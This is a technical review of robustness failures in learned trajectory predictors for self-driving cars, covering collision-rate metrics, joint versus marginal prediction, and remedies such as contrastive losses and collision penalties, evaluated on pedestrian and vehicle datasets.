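# Robustness failures of learned trajectory predictors in driving: colliding paths, adversarial inputs and shifts in agent density

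## What does a trajectory predictor do, and how is it judged?

A trajectory predictor is a neural network that takes the recent motion of the road users around a self-driving car, usually with a map, and outputs their likely positions over the next few seconds. Researchers also call it a motion forecasting model, and they call the road users agents, whether these are cars, cyclists or pedestrians, moving or parked. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, so a driving system that used only current positions would often act too late.

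Earlier systems extrapolated each agent's speed and heading, or chose from a hand-written list of manoeuvres. Extrapolation is reliable only over short horizons, as Yao (2026) recounts in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, and the lists are hard to tune for dense city streets. Learned predictors replaced these methods once large recordings of traffic became available. Wilson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Argoverse 2* that such recordings need no hand labelling, because developers can hide the last few seconds, have the network predict them, and compare the prediction with what was recorded.

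Learned trajectory predictors have three documented weaknesses. They predict paths that collide with each other. Small, deliberately crafted changes in the observed motion can mislead them. They also lose accuracy when features that shouldn't matter, such as the number of agents in the scene, differ from the training data. How severe each weakness appears depends a good deal on what the network outputs and how researchers measure its errors.

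### Between perception and planning

In the usual modular design, perception software turns camera, radar and laser-scanner data into a list of agents with positions and speeds. The predictor forecasts the agents' paths. The planner then discards candidate paths for the car that might end in a collision and picks a safe one from the rest. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives Waymo as an example of this design and Tesla as an example of the alternative, an end-to-end network that works from camera images. But competitive end-to-end systems usually keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task, according to Yao, so predictor failures matter there too.

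A strict one-way sequence from prediction to planning ignores the self-driving car's effect on other agents, which slow down if it pulls out. According to Yao, this sequence is known to make cars overly cautious. The standard benchmarks nonetheless score the predictor on its own. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) adds that they tend to assume perfect, noise-free input from perception. A benchmark score therefore measures accuracy on recorded traffic rather than crash risk.

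### From past positions to several futures

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which illustrates the task. The input for each agent is eleven snapshots a tenth of a second apart, ten from the past second and one from the present. Each gives the agent's position, size, heading and velocity. The network also receives the state of the traffic lights and a map made of chains of points that trace lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges and crosswalks. From this it has to predict 80 future positions per agent, covering the next eight seconds.

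*Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) divides the typical network into three parts. The paper is about pedestrians, but the division also fits vehicle models. An encoder compresses each agent's history into a vector. An interaction module combines information from different agents, because a driver's past motion alone is not enough to tell that someone is about to step into the road. A decoder turns the result into future positions.

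Some interaction modules lay a grid around the target agent and record in each cell whether a neighbour is there, or how fast it moves relative to the target. Most recent vehicle models use attention instead. For the target agent $i$ the network computes a "query" vector $q_i$, and for every agent $j$ a "key" vector $u_j$ and a "value" vector that carries the information to pass on. It then adds up the value vectors with the weights

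$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot u_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot u_m/\sqrt{D})}$$

where $D$ is the length of the key vectors. A neighbour whose key matches the query gets a large weight. Note that the exponential is never zero. Unless the designer masks some agents out, every agent in the scene contributes something to the target's prediction, down to the parked car across the street, and only training can push an irrelevant agent's weight towards nothing.

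The decoder has to handle several possible futures for the same past. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an intersection in a lane marked for both straight on and left. A single prediction chosen to keep the average error low would fall between the two paths, where no car would go. Most predictors therefore output $K$ alternative futures, called modes, and many assign a probability to each. $K$ is usually 6 in driving benchmarks and 20 in pedestrian benchmarks.

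### Marginal and joint prediction

A marginal predictor outputs futures for each agent separately. A joint predictor outputs futures for the whole scene, each made up of paths that the agents would follow together. Waymo runs a competition for each type. According to *MotionLM* (2023), entries to the marginal challenge must contain six trajectories per target agent with their likelihoods, and entries to the interactive challenge must contain six weighted pairs of trajectories for two interacting agents.

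A network with an interaction module is not necessarily a joint predictor. Most models that output independent futures do take the neighbours into account, as Ettinger and colleagues stress, but they use only the neighbours' past and predict each future separately. With six modes for each of two cars there are 36 combinations, and a marginal predictor can rank them only by the product of the two probabilities, which is what Ettinger and colleagues used to convert their marginal models. They also trained one simple network both ways on pairs of interacting vehicles. Averaged over all steps of the eight-second forecast, the best joint prediction was off by 3.81 metres with joint training and 4.16 metres with marginal training. Averaged over the first three seconds, both versions were off by 0.65 metres. The gain is modest and appears only later in the forecast, as expected, since an interaction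 takes time to develop.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, and two losses are common. A displacement loss measures distance from the path the agent really took. With several modes the usual form is

$$L = \min_{k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_t - s_t \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the true position at step $t$, $\hat{s}^{\,k}_t$ the position in mode $k$, and $T$ the number of future steps. Only the mode nearest the truth gets corrected, which leaves the others free to cover other possibilities. A likelihood loss works on probabilities instead. The pedestrian networks of Kothari and colleagues output a bell-shaped distribution over the next velocity at each step, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gave to what the person did. Neither loss contains a term for contact between agents. Networks have to pick up collision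 avoidance implicitly, from the fact that recorded people and cars rarely collide, and a marginal predictor has to do so without any link between the futures it outputs.

### The datasets

Four datasets supply most of the evidence.

- ETH-UCY contains only pedestrians, filmed in five places and mapped as if from above, with 3.2 seconds of input and 4.8 seconds to predict.
- nuScenes has about 1,000 twenty-second segments from Boston and Singapore, and its prediction task covers vehicles over six seconds.
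- Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenes from six cities, with five seconds of input and six to predict.
- Waymo Open Motion has more than 100,000 twenty-second segments from six US cities, which its makers selected for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns.

The standard ETH-UCY procedure is to train on four of the five places and test on the fifth. The pedestrian data is easy to work with, and many of the early robustness results used it. Those results do not necessarily apply to cars, which cannot stop or turn within a step as a person can. The driving datasets vary a lot in how crowded their scenes are. In Waymo, 46% of scenes have more than 32 agents, and 11% have more than 64.

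### Displacement errors

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over all future steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T \rVert$$

For a predictor with $K$ modes, minADE and minFDE take the smallest value among them:

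$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_t - s_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_T - s_T \rVert$$

Pedestrian papers often write plain ADE and FDE when they mean these minimum versions.

Suppose a car drives straight at 10 metres per second and has travelled 10, 20 and 30 metres after one, two and three seconds. A predictor outputs two modes. In the first, the car brakes and reaches 9, 16 and 21 metres, which gives errors of 1, 4 and 9 metres, an ADE of 4.67 metres and an FDE of 9 metres. In the second, it keeps its speed but drifts sideways by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, which gives an ADE of 1.0 metre and an FDE of 1.5 metres. The minADE is therefore 1.0 metre and the minFDE is 1.5 metres.

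minADE and minFDE don't depend on the predicted probabilities, so minADE would still be 1.0 if the predictor had put 90% on braking. Some benchmarks therefore report a Brier version of minFDE, which adds $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the best mode. Here that comes to 1.5 + 0.81 = 2.31. The minimum also shrinks when a model outputs more modes. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more predictions, while a measure that accounts for confidence levelled off. Kothari and colleagues recommend three modes rather than twenty because a model that spread twenty paths evenly, whatever the input, could score well.

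Now add a second car, which waits at a side road. In the braking mode the predictor has it waiting, with an error of 0.2 metres. In the other mode it pulls out, with an error of 5.0. The marginal score takes each car's best mode separately and averages 1.0 and 0.2 to get 0.6 metres. The joint score has to choose one mode for the whole scene:

$$\text{joint minADE}_K = \min_{k}\frac{1}{AT}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_{a,t} - s_{a,t} \rVert$$

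where $A$ is the number of agents. The braking mode averages 2.43 metres and the other 3.0, so the joint score is 2.43, about four times the marginal one. The marginal score belongs to a scene that the predictor never output, in which the first car drives on and the second waits. The gap is real in practice. On pedestrian data with twenty modes, Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, found that joint errors were often twice the marginal ones that papers had reported.

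Miss rate is the share of cases in which no mode ends up close enough to the truth. For $N$ cases and a threshold $d$,

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\min_{k}\lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_{n,T} - s_{n,T}\rVert > d\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Argoverse 2 sets $d$ at 2 metres. Waymo uses separate limits along and across the direction of travel, 6 and 3 metres at the eight-second mark, and halves both for agents slower than 1.4 metres per second.

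### Collision rate is not one metric

Displacement error leaves out whether the predicted paths are compatible with other traffic, and collision rate is supposed to fill the gap. Its general form is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,\lVert \hat{s}_{i,t} - p_{j,t}\rVert < d \ \text{ for some } j \neq i \text{ and some } t\,\right]$$

and the trouble lies in $p_j$, the path of the other agent. Some papers put the other agent's predicted path there, some its real path. They also disagree about the threshold and about what they count. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, for example, test vehicle predictions against real paths on Waymo data, while the official Waymo measure, the overlap rate, uses both.

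| Source | Agents | Other path | What counts as contact | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Pedestrians | Predicted | Within 0.2 m | Agents, in the best joint sample or averaged over all samples |
| Ettinger and colleagues, official measure | All types | Predicted and real | Bounding boxes overlap | Most confident joint predictions |
| Ettinger and colleagues, dataset analysis | All types | Real | Bounding boxes overlap | Predicted agents |
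| Navarro and colleagues | Vehicles | Real | Within 0.25 m | Scenarios |

Models can rank differently depending on whether collisions are counted against the neighbours' predicted paths or their real ones. Kothari and colleagues computed both on simulated pedestrians. Predicted paths collided with each other in 11.7% of cases for a network with a simple occupancy grid, against 0.6% for one that used the relative velocities of the nearest neighbours. When measured against the neighbours' real paths, the grid network did slightly better, with 4.9% against 5.3%. Comparing predicted paths with each other tests whether the forecasts are consistent, while the comparison with real paths also depends on whether they were right. If two people pass each other on the left and the model had both passing on the right, the forecast is consistent but may still cross someone's real path. For a marginal predictor,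 comparing predicted paths also requires choosing which mode of one agent to pair with which mode of the other.

Thresholds matter at least as much. On the Waymo data, Ettinger and colleagues found that a basic network's most likely path overlapped another agent's real bounding box for 27.9% of vehicles. Navarro and colleagues report rates between about 2% and 7% on an ordinary test split of the same dataset. Better models cannot explain much of the difference, because even their deliberately naive network, which receives neither the map nor neighbouring agents as input, stays below 5%. Most of the gap probably comes from how each study defines a collision and which target agents it chooses. If the 0.25-metre threshold is the distance between the centres of two cars, the cars must overlap almost completely before the metric counts a collision.

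The time window for counting collisions also varies. *Social NCE* (Liu, Yan and Alahi, 2020) counted them over only the first four predicted steps for two of its pedestrian models, and over the whole horizon for others. A collision rate is close to meaningless without its definition, and comparing rates across papers is mostly a mistake.

Models can be compared fairly within one paper, and such comparisons show that low displacement error does not guarantee a low collision rate. In the ordinary test split of Navarro and colleagues, the naive network's best mode misses the final position by 10.7 metres on average. Wayformer, a much larger attention-based network, cuts this to 2.3 metres but has a higher collision rate, 6.1% against 4.6%. Part of the reason may be that a path ten metres from where any car went is less likely to meet a real car.

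### Robustness and the three failures

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) defines a predictor as robust if its outputs stay consistent when the observed history changes slightly, and if what it learned holds beyond the training data. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input chosen by optimisation to make the prediction fail, test the first condition most severely. Distribution shift, a systematic difference between the scenes a model was trained on and those it is later used on, tests the second.

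If robustness is measured as the loss of accuracy under such conditions, a bad predictor can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. Navarro and colleagues therefore compute two scores. Quality compares a model's errors with those of the naive network, and stability compares them with the same model's errors when there is no shift. The two scores ranked the models in nearly opposite orders.

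The grouping of the three failures comes from *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023), which lists colliding trajectories, vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, and worse performance when a spurious feature such as agent density shifts. A spurious feature is an input property that correlates with future motion in the training data but does not cause it, and agent density is the number of agents in a scene or a given area. The paper cites *Social NCE* for the collisions, *AdvDO* (Cao and colleagues, 2022) and a 2022 paper by Saadatnejad and colleagues for the adversarial results, and a 2022 paper by Liu, Cadei and colleagues for the density shift. Alexandre Alahi of EPFL in Lausanne is an author of *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* and of three of these four cited papers.

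The list summarizes separate findings, and nobody has tested it as a single theory. The failures also do not fit one definition, because a predictor can produce colliding paths on ordinary input, without any perturbation or shift. Some of the failures overlap, as Weng and colleagues describe the attacks of Saadatnejad and colleagues as causing colliding predictions. A common cause would be a much stronger claim, since it would suggest that a remedy for one failure should reduce the other two. Rahimi and colleagues neither assert nor test this. Their experiments examine how a prediction changes when a neighbour disappears from the scene. They measure displacement errors and the estimated influence of neighbours, but they do not measure collision rates or include adversarial attacks.

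## How often do predicted paths collide, and what reduces it?

In experiments published between 2023 and 2026, the collision rate of predicted paths ranged from 1% to 37%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how collisions were counted. The three main remedies researchers have tried are contrastive training, which adds examples of places where an agent should not be, adding a penalty for contact to the loss, and predicting agents' paths jointly. Each has lowered the rate in at least one experiment, but the reductions are mostly modest. On the standard pedestrian data, predicted people still collide about ten times as often as real ones.

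### Why accurate predictions collide

Suppose two cars reach a narrow crossing at the same moment. In the recordings exactly one of them goes first, each equally often, and the other waits. A marginal predictor that has learned this perfectly gives each car a 50% chance of going. Multiplying the probabilities gives four combinations:

| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | 25% (in the data: 0%) | 25% (in the data: 50%) |
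| Car A waits | 25% (in the data: 50%) | 25% (in the data: 0%) |

Both cars enter the crossing in a quarter of the combinations, although this never happens in the data. More training data would not help, because each car's own forecast is already correct, but the forecasts don't capture how the two cars' movements depend on each other.

If one car is more likely to go first, multiplying the cars' separate probabilities also ranks the outcomes incorrectly. Suppose car A goes first 60% of the time. The product gives 36% to A going while B waits, 24% to a crash, 24% to both waiting, and 16% to B going while A waits. That last outcome actually happens 40% of the time, yet the product ranks it below the crash. The problem persists with more cars. At a four-way stop where each of four cars has a 25% chance of going next, the product gives a 26% probability that two or more go at once.

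*SRA* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that an interaction module does not solve the problem of colliding paths in predictors that generate many sampled futures. The module summarizes interactions once, from the past, when both cars were still approaching. Whether their paths cross depends on the futures themselves and varies from one sample to the next, so the summary cannot contain that information.

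The usual losses are a second cause. They measure only the distance from the recorded path and ignore the direction of the error. Two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, driving side by side in lanes 3.5 metres apart have 1.7 metres between them. A forecast that moves each car 0.9 metres towards the other makes them touch, yet it has the same displacement error as one that moves each car 0.9 metres outwards. An error of 0.9 metres is small by benchmark standards. SIMPL, the vehicle network used as the baseline in *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), misses the final position on Argoverse 2 by 0.89 metres on average, even when only each agent's best mode is counted.

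The training data does little to correct this, because pedestrians and drivers nearly always avoid each other. On ETH-UCY, Weng and colleagues found that only 0.5% of real pedestrians come within 0.2 metres of another person. A network trained on such recordings gets thousands of examples of successful avoidance and hardly any of failure. The space next to a neighbour is usually empty, but nothing in the data marks it as off limits. To get examples of failure, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion-aware Multi-agent Trajectory Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, recorded traffic in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, where crashes are harmless. Their 3,300 clips contain 27,813 vehicle trajectories and 890 collisions. However, the game's software controls the traffic and may not drive as people do.

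Best-of-K scoring hides collisions between predicted paths, and using it as the training loss probably makes them worse. With twenty modes per person and $N$ people, a marginal score can choose any of $20^N$ combinations, which is 3.2 million for five people. Weng and colleagues noticed a side effect when they plotted the predictions of AgentFormer, an attention-based pedestrian network. It often predicted that standing people would suddenly walk off, although only about 5.5% of the people in the data do this. A marginal loss doesn't penalize such a mode as long as another mode is close to the truth, and occasionally the mode is the best one. A joint score chooses among only twenty whole scenes, but it also ignores the nineteen it doesn't select, any of which may contain collisions.

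### Changing the loss: the pedestrian evidence

If the losses cause part of the problem, a different loss should reduce it. Weng and colleagues tested this on pedestrians. They first rescored seven published networks on ETH-UCY, with twenty modes and no map. The ratio of joint to marginal error ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 for the average error and from 1.1 to 2.4 for the final-position error.

The gap between marginal and joint error is much larger in crowded scenes. MemoNet has the lowest marginal error of the seven networks. In the ETH scene, which averages 1.4 people, its error rises from 0.41 metres to 0.50 when scored jointly. In the University scene, which averages 25.7, it rises from 0.24 to 0.69. Crowding should widen the gap because joint scoring requires a single mode to be right about everyone at once, whereas the two scores are identical when only one person is present. MemoNet drops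 to third place on joint error, behind AgentFormer and View Vertically.

Weng and colleagues then retrained those two networks with an extra term in the loss. Leaving out the parts that they did not change, the new loss is

$$L = \sum_{n}\min_{k}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_n - y_n\rVert^2 \;+\; \omega\,\min_{k}\sum_{n}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_n - y_n\rVert^2$$

where $y_n$ is the true path of person $n$, $\hat{y}^{\,k}_n$ the path in mode $k$, and $\omega$ a weight. The first term is the marginal loss. The second is its joint counterpart, which picks one mode for the whole scene and corrects everybody in it.

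| | AgentFormer | With joint term | View Vertically | With joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ADE | 0.384 m | 0.357 m | 0.408 m | 0.392 m |
| Marginal ADE | 0.233 m | 0.245 m | 0.267 m | 0.292 m |
| Collision rate, first measure | 6.3% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Collision rate, second measure | 14.8% | 15.9% | 25.4% | 26.8% |

The main results, 7% lower joint error and 16% fewer collisions, are for AgentFormer. Its marginal error also rose by about 5%, a trade-off that Weng and colleagues consider worthwhile.

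The collision result is weaker than the headline 16% drop suggests. The paper defines two collision rates, one averaged over all twenty modes and one for the single mode closest to the truth. Its main table labels them in conflicting order, but its other tables indicate that the drop is in the average over all modes. The drop is either 14% or 16%, depending on the table. On the closest-mode rate, the retrained AgentFormer does slightly worse. View Vertically does worse on both rates, even though its joint error improved by 4%.

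About nine tenths of the drop in AgentFormer's five-scene average collision rate also comes from the University scene, where the rate fell from 20.4% to 16.3%. In the Zara 2 scene, the joint error fell by 15%, more than in University, but the collision rate barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.5%.

Weng and colleagues also split the results by type of interaction. The rate fell from 10.3% to 8.4% for people walking in groups and from 12.4% to 10.3% for people following someone. It fell least proportionally, from 20.1% to 18.0%, for people who had to avoid someone heading in a different direction. This last case most resembles the two cars at the crossing, and it had the highest rate before and after.

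In a further test, training AgentFormer with the joint term alone reduced the collision rate to 5.1%, the lowest of all the versions. But the joint error was 0.386 metres, no better than the original network's, and the marginal error was a quarter higher. So lower joint error and fewer collisions don't reliably go together. This makes sense because the joint term pulls one mode per scene towards the truth and doesn't measure contact in any mode. The experiment shows that the choice of loss affects collisions, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that optimising for joint error naturally improves collision avoidance.

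### Recent rates

*Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Bae and Jeon, October 2026) gives a more recent comparison on ETH-UCY. It reports collision rates from 2.1% to 3.0% for six pedestrian networks, and 3.7% for an ensemble that combines the outputs of several. For vehicles, *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) compares six networks on the NGSIM recordings of two Californian freeways, I-80 and US-101, and reports rates from 8.7% to 17.1%. The table lists these rates with the other results.

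| Source | Agents | What counts as a collision | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, first measure | Pedestrians | Two predicted paths within 0.2 m | Agents, over all 20 modes | 5.4–11.3% |
| Weng and colleagues, second measure | Pedestrians | Two predicted paths within 0.2 m | Agents, in the mode closest to the truth | 14.8–37.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | Pedestrians | Protocol of *Social NCE* | Sampled futures | 2.1–3.7% |
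| Wang and colleagues | Vehicles and other scored agents | Any pair closer than a "safe" distance, value not given | Scenes, in one selected mode | 1–2% |
| Asamoah and colleagues | Vehicles | Any pair closer than 2 m | Scenes, with one forecast per vehicle | 8.7–17.1% |

The two papers behind the first three rows use the same data and number of samples, but they count collisions differently, and no network has a collision rate in both. We therefore can't conclude from these rows that pedestrian networks improved severalfold between 2023 and 2026.

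The vehicle rows are even harder to compare. A scene counts as a collision if any pair in it gets too close, so the rate grows with the number of pairs. If every scene on I-80 had six vehicles, which make fifteen pairs, and the pairs were independent, a rate of 8.7% per scene would mean only about 0.6% per pair. But the 2-metre limit is lenient for cars. Two 4.5-metre cars in the same lane touch when their centres are 4.5 metres apart, and at less than 2 metres they overlap by more than half their length.

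Wang and colleagues report collision rates for the predicted scene whose outcome was closest to the recorded one. That scene probably has fewer collisions than the others, because almost nobody collides in the recordings. A driving system can't know in advance which scene will be closest, so the rate across all six predicted scenes would be more useful, and it is likely to be higher.

The rates are easier to interpret within the comparison by Lee and colleagues. They started with LMTraj, a network that writes coordinates as text, much as a language model writes words. They refined it with reinforcement learning, which trains a network by scoring its own outputs. A predicted path scored higher the closer it was to the true path and to the forecasts of five other networks, and it lost points when the five comparisons disagreed. The collision rate fell from 2.54% to 2.11%, although the score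 had no term for collisions.

Two other ways of using the same five networks reduced LMTraj's average displacement error from 0.224 to 0.218 metres but raised its collision rate. Training LMTraj to imitate the networks directly gave a collision rate of 2.92%, and scoring each path only by its best match among the five gave 2.79%. This is further evidence that a network can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. The ensemble's high rate may have the same cause as the crossing example, since nothing makes paths from different networks fit together. Lee and colleagues caution that the spread of the samples also affects the collision rate, and that they did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may not mean much.

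Their paper also measures how close people come to each other without touching. In the real data, 22.5% of pedestrians have someone within 0.45 metres. The share is 25.7% in LMTraj's predictions, 26% to 27% for the four numerical networks compared, and 23.4% for the refined network. Predicted people therefore crowd each other slightly more than real ones, a systematic error that a collision count with a small threshold would miss.

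### Training on places to avoid

*Social NCE*, by Liu, Yan and Alahi, creates artificial negative examples because nobody can record real collisions in quantity. Every recording shows where each neighbour will be at a given future moment, and the method uses spots right beside those positions as examples of where the target agent should not be at that moment.

During training, the network turns its summary of the scene into a vector $q$. A small additional network turns a place and a time into a vector of the same length: $k^+$ for the place where the agent really went, and $k^-_1, \dots, k^-_M$ for $M$ places around the neighbours. The extra loss is

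$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k^+/\tau)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp(q\cdot k^-_m/\tau)}$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the examples. NCE stands for noise-contrastive estimation, the general name for training a model to tell real examples from artificial ones. Take a single negative example and $\tau = 1$. If the real place and the forbidden one match $q$ equally well, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the real place leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13. To get there, the summary has to contain information on where the neighbours are heading, and the part of the network that outputs the paths can then use it.

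Liu, Yan and Alahi report lower collision rates for several pedestrian predictors, and also for robots that learned to move through simulated crowds. Their method adds no computation after training, because the extra parts are no longer needed. It doesn't guarantee collision-free paths, because the loss is applied to the network's internal representation rather than its output. A network can therefore encode a neighbour's future position correctly and still predict a path through it.

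The distance between the negative examples and other pedestrians also matters. More than a fifth of the real pedestrians in ETH-UCY have someone within 0.45 metres, many of them presumably friends walking side by side. Placing negative examples at that distance trains the network to treat normal behaviour as wrong.

None of these experiments involves cars. The principle should carry over, but a ring of points around the neighbour suits a person better than a car, which is more than twice as long as it is wide. Negative examples for cars would have to match the vehicle's outline and heading. They would also have to allow for normal driving, where oncoming cars may pass with little more than a metre between them.

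### Penalties for contact

A more direct approach is to add the collision itself to the loss. Asamoah and colleagues do this in their freeway network, DSiGAT, which observes up to six vehicles for three seconds and predicts the next four. It outputs a single path for each vehicle, together with the probabilities that the vehicle will keep its lane, move left or move right. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{scene}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)T}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\!\left(0,\; D-\lVert \hat{s}_{i,t}-\hat{s}_{j,t}\rVert\right)$$

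with $D$ = 2 metres, $N$ vehicles and $T$ = 40 future steps. It is zero while all vehicles stay at least 2 metres apart. If two of them come within 1.5 metres, that pair contributes 0.5 at that step, and training pushes both paths apart.

DSiGAT had the lowest collision rates in the comparison, 8.7% on I-80 and 9.3% on US-101. Both are about a fifth lower than those of the next best network, GRIP++, which had 10.9% and 11.6%. It is doubtful whether the penalty caused this reduction.

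DSiGAT's predicted paths may also collide less because they are more accurate. Its error four seconds ahead on I-80 is 1.34 metres, against 2.14 for GRIP++. Since the real cars did not collide, more accurate paths should collide less even without a collision penalty. The paper tests the network with and without the penalty, but measures only how well it recognises lane changes. The average score was 88.6% without the penalty and 90.5% with it.

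The other reason is that the penalty is weak. Asamoah and colleagues multiply it by 0.5 and add it to the ordinary squared error, which has a weight of 1. In a scene with six vehicles, the penalty's pull on a predicted point is then about a tenth of the pull from a one-metre position error. The two balance when the point is about 10 centimetres from where the squared error alone would put it. This calculation assumes that each point can move freely, which is not true in a real network, but it suggests that the penalty can do little except in marginal cases. Asamoah and colleagues also found that raising the weight much beyond 0.5 made both the predicted paths and the recognition of lane changes worse.

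A collision penalty also can't make a network that outputs one path predict several. DSiGAT forms its path by averaging three candidate paths, weighted by the probabilities of the three manoeuvres. If keeping the lane and moving left are equally likely, the average ends up near the lane marking, and the penalty can only push that path away from a neighbour.

Xie and colleagues use a softer form of guidance. For each pair of vehicles they compute an estimated time to collision from the relative position $\Delta p$ and relative velocity $\Delta v$:

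$$t_c = \max\!\left(0,\; -\frac{\Delta p\cdot\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2}\right)$$

Xie and colleagues train one network to learn typical patterns of $1/t_c$ across whole scenes, which they call congestion patterns. A second network makes the predictions, and its training loss includes a penalty for deviating from these patterns. They report that the model can generate collision-free predictions on their video-game data and that its accuracy on the US-101 recordings is competitive.

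However, the formula gives only the time at which two vehicles will be closest, not how far apart they will be then. Two oncoming cars 40 metres apart, each travelling at 10 metres per second, get $t_c$ = 2 seconds whether they are about to crash head-on or will pass safely in separate lanes. The network must distinguish these cases using other information.

### Predicting whole scenes

Joint prediction addresses the cause of the predicted collision in the crossing example. Suppose the network outputs two modes, each predicting paths for both cars, and training corrects only the mode closest to what happened. Recordings in which A goes first train one mode to predict that A goes and B waits, and recordings in which B goes first train the other to predict the reverse. Neither mode is trained to predict a crash, because no recording has both cars going.

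Wang and colleagues changed the SIMPL network in this way. For each training scene they add up the final errors of all agents in each of the six modes, choose the mode with the smallest total, and correct every path in it. This is close to the joint term that Weng and colleagues used for pedestrians, but here it replaces the marginal term and does not supplement it. They then compared three ways to obtain a scene on the Argoverse 2 validation data:

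| Method | Final error | Miss rate | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPL, best mode chosen for each agent | 0.89 m | 10% | 2% |
| SIMPL, same mode number for all agents | 2.44 m | 38% | 2% |
| Scene-level loss | 1.52 m | 24% | 1% |

The collision rate appears to halve, but the paper reports it to only two decimals, so the true change could be anything from almost nothing (say, 1.51% to 1.49%) to a fall by a factor of four or five. With 25,000 validation scenes, a third decimal would have shown how large the fall was.

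The loss in accuracy is also harder to judge than it looks from the table. The first row has a much lower displacement error, but a real driving system could not produce it, because choosing each agent's best mode requires knowing the future. A system could output the second row, but Wang and colleagues picked its mode by the error of one target agent and their own method's mode by the error of all agents. Part of the gap between 2.44 and 1.52 metres must come from this difference in selection.

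Scene-level modes are difficult mainly because the number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of crossings. One crossing has two outcomes, two unrelated crossings in the same scene have four, and three have eight, which is more than the usual six modes. A marginal predictor covers all eight with two modes per car, but it also includes the crashes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that joint prediction is more prone to mode collapse, in which the modes all end up nearly the same. They also note that the probabilities attached to whole scenes lose their practical meaning, which matters because a planner uses them to decide how much weight to give each of the six scenes.

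Other designs try to keep the number of combinations under control:

- M2I, as Wang and colleagues describe it, first decides which of two agents influences the other, predicts that agent, and then predicts the second one's reaction to the result. At the crossing this works well if the network picks the right leader.
- JFP, a 2023 method, keeps several candidate paths per agent and scores pairs of them for compatibility. According to Asamoah and colleagues, this reduced implausible overlaps. Scoring pairs is much cheaper than scoring every full combination, of which there are about 60 million for ten agents with six modes each.
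- *MotionLM* generates the paths of interacting agents together, step by step, so that each agent's next move can depend on what the others have done so far in the same predicted future.

A newer approach lets the predicted paths influence each other during prediction. It suits diffusion models and related predictors, which start from a rough guess and refine it over several steps. At each step, the module by Jeong and colleagues uses the current predicted paths to find up to five relevant neighbours for every agent, then corrects the agent's path to account for them. Agents whose future is fairly certain influence uncertain ones more than the reverse.

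Without this certainty weighting, restricting the network to a few neighbours increased the average error in five of nine tests on sports data, probably because the early guesses are too rough to show which neighbours matter. With it, the average error fell in every test, and the mean improvement over three sports datasets and one pedestrian dataset was 5.8%. On the pedestrian data alone, the improvements were smaller, between 1.3% and 3.6%. Jeong and colleagues did not measure collisions or test the module on road traffic with a map, so its value for cars is unknown.

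Marginal prediction also has advantages. In a survey of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out that single-agent models take less computation to run, are simpler to train, and match the information available to a self-driving car, which has no access to other drivers' intentions. The last argument is incomplete, because a car that can't tell which driver will go first at a crossing can still predict fairly confidently that they won't both go, and a marginal forecast cannot express that.

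### Is every predicted collision an error?

Some predicted collisions are correct, because real people do make contact. Jeong and colleagues leave collision rate out of their evaluation because basketball, soccer and football players often bump into each other, so the metric would penalize correct predictions. This objection applies less strongly to pedestrians. In the data of Weng and colleagues, 2.1% of the real people in the crowded University scene count as colliding, as do 2.8% of those who walk behind someone else. A pedestrian predictor's collision rate should therefore match the rate in the recordings rather than be zero.

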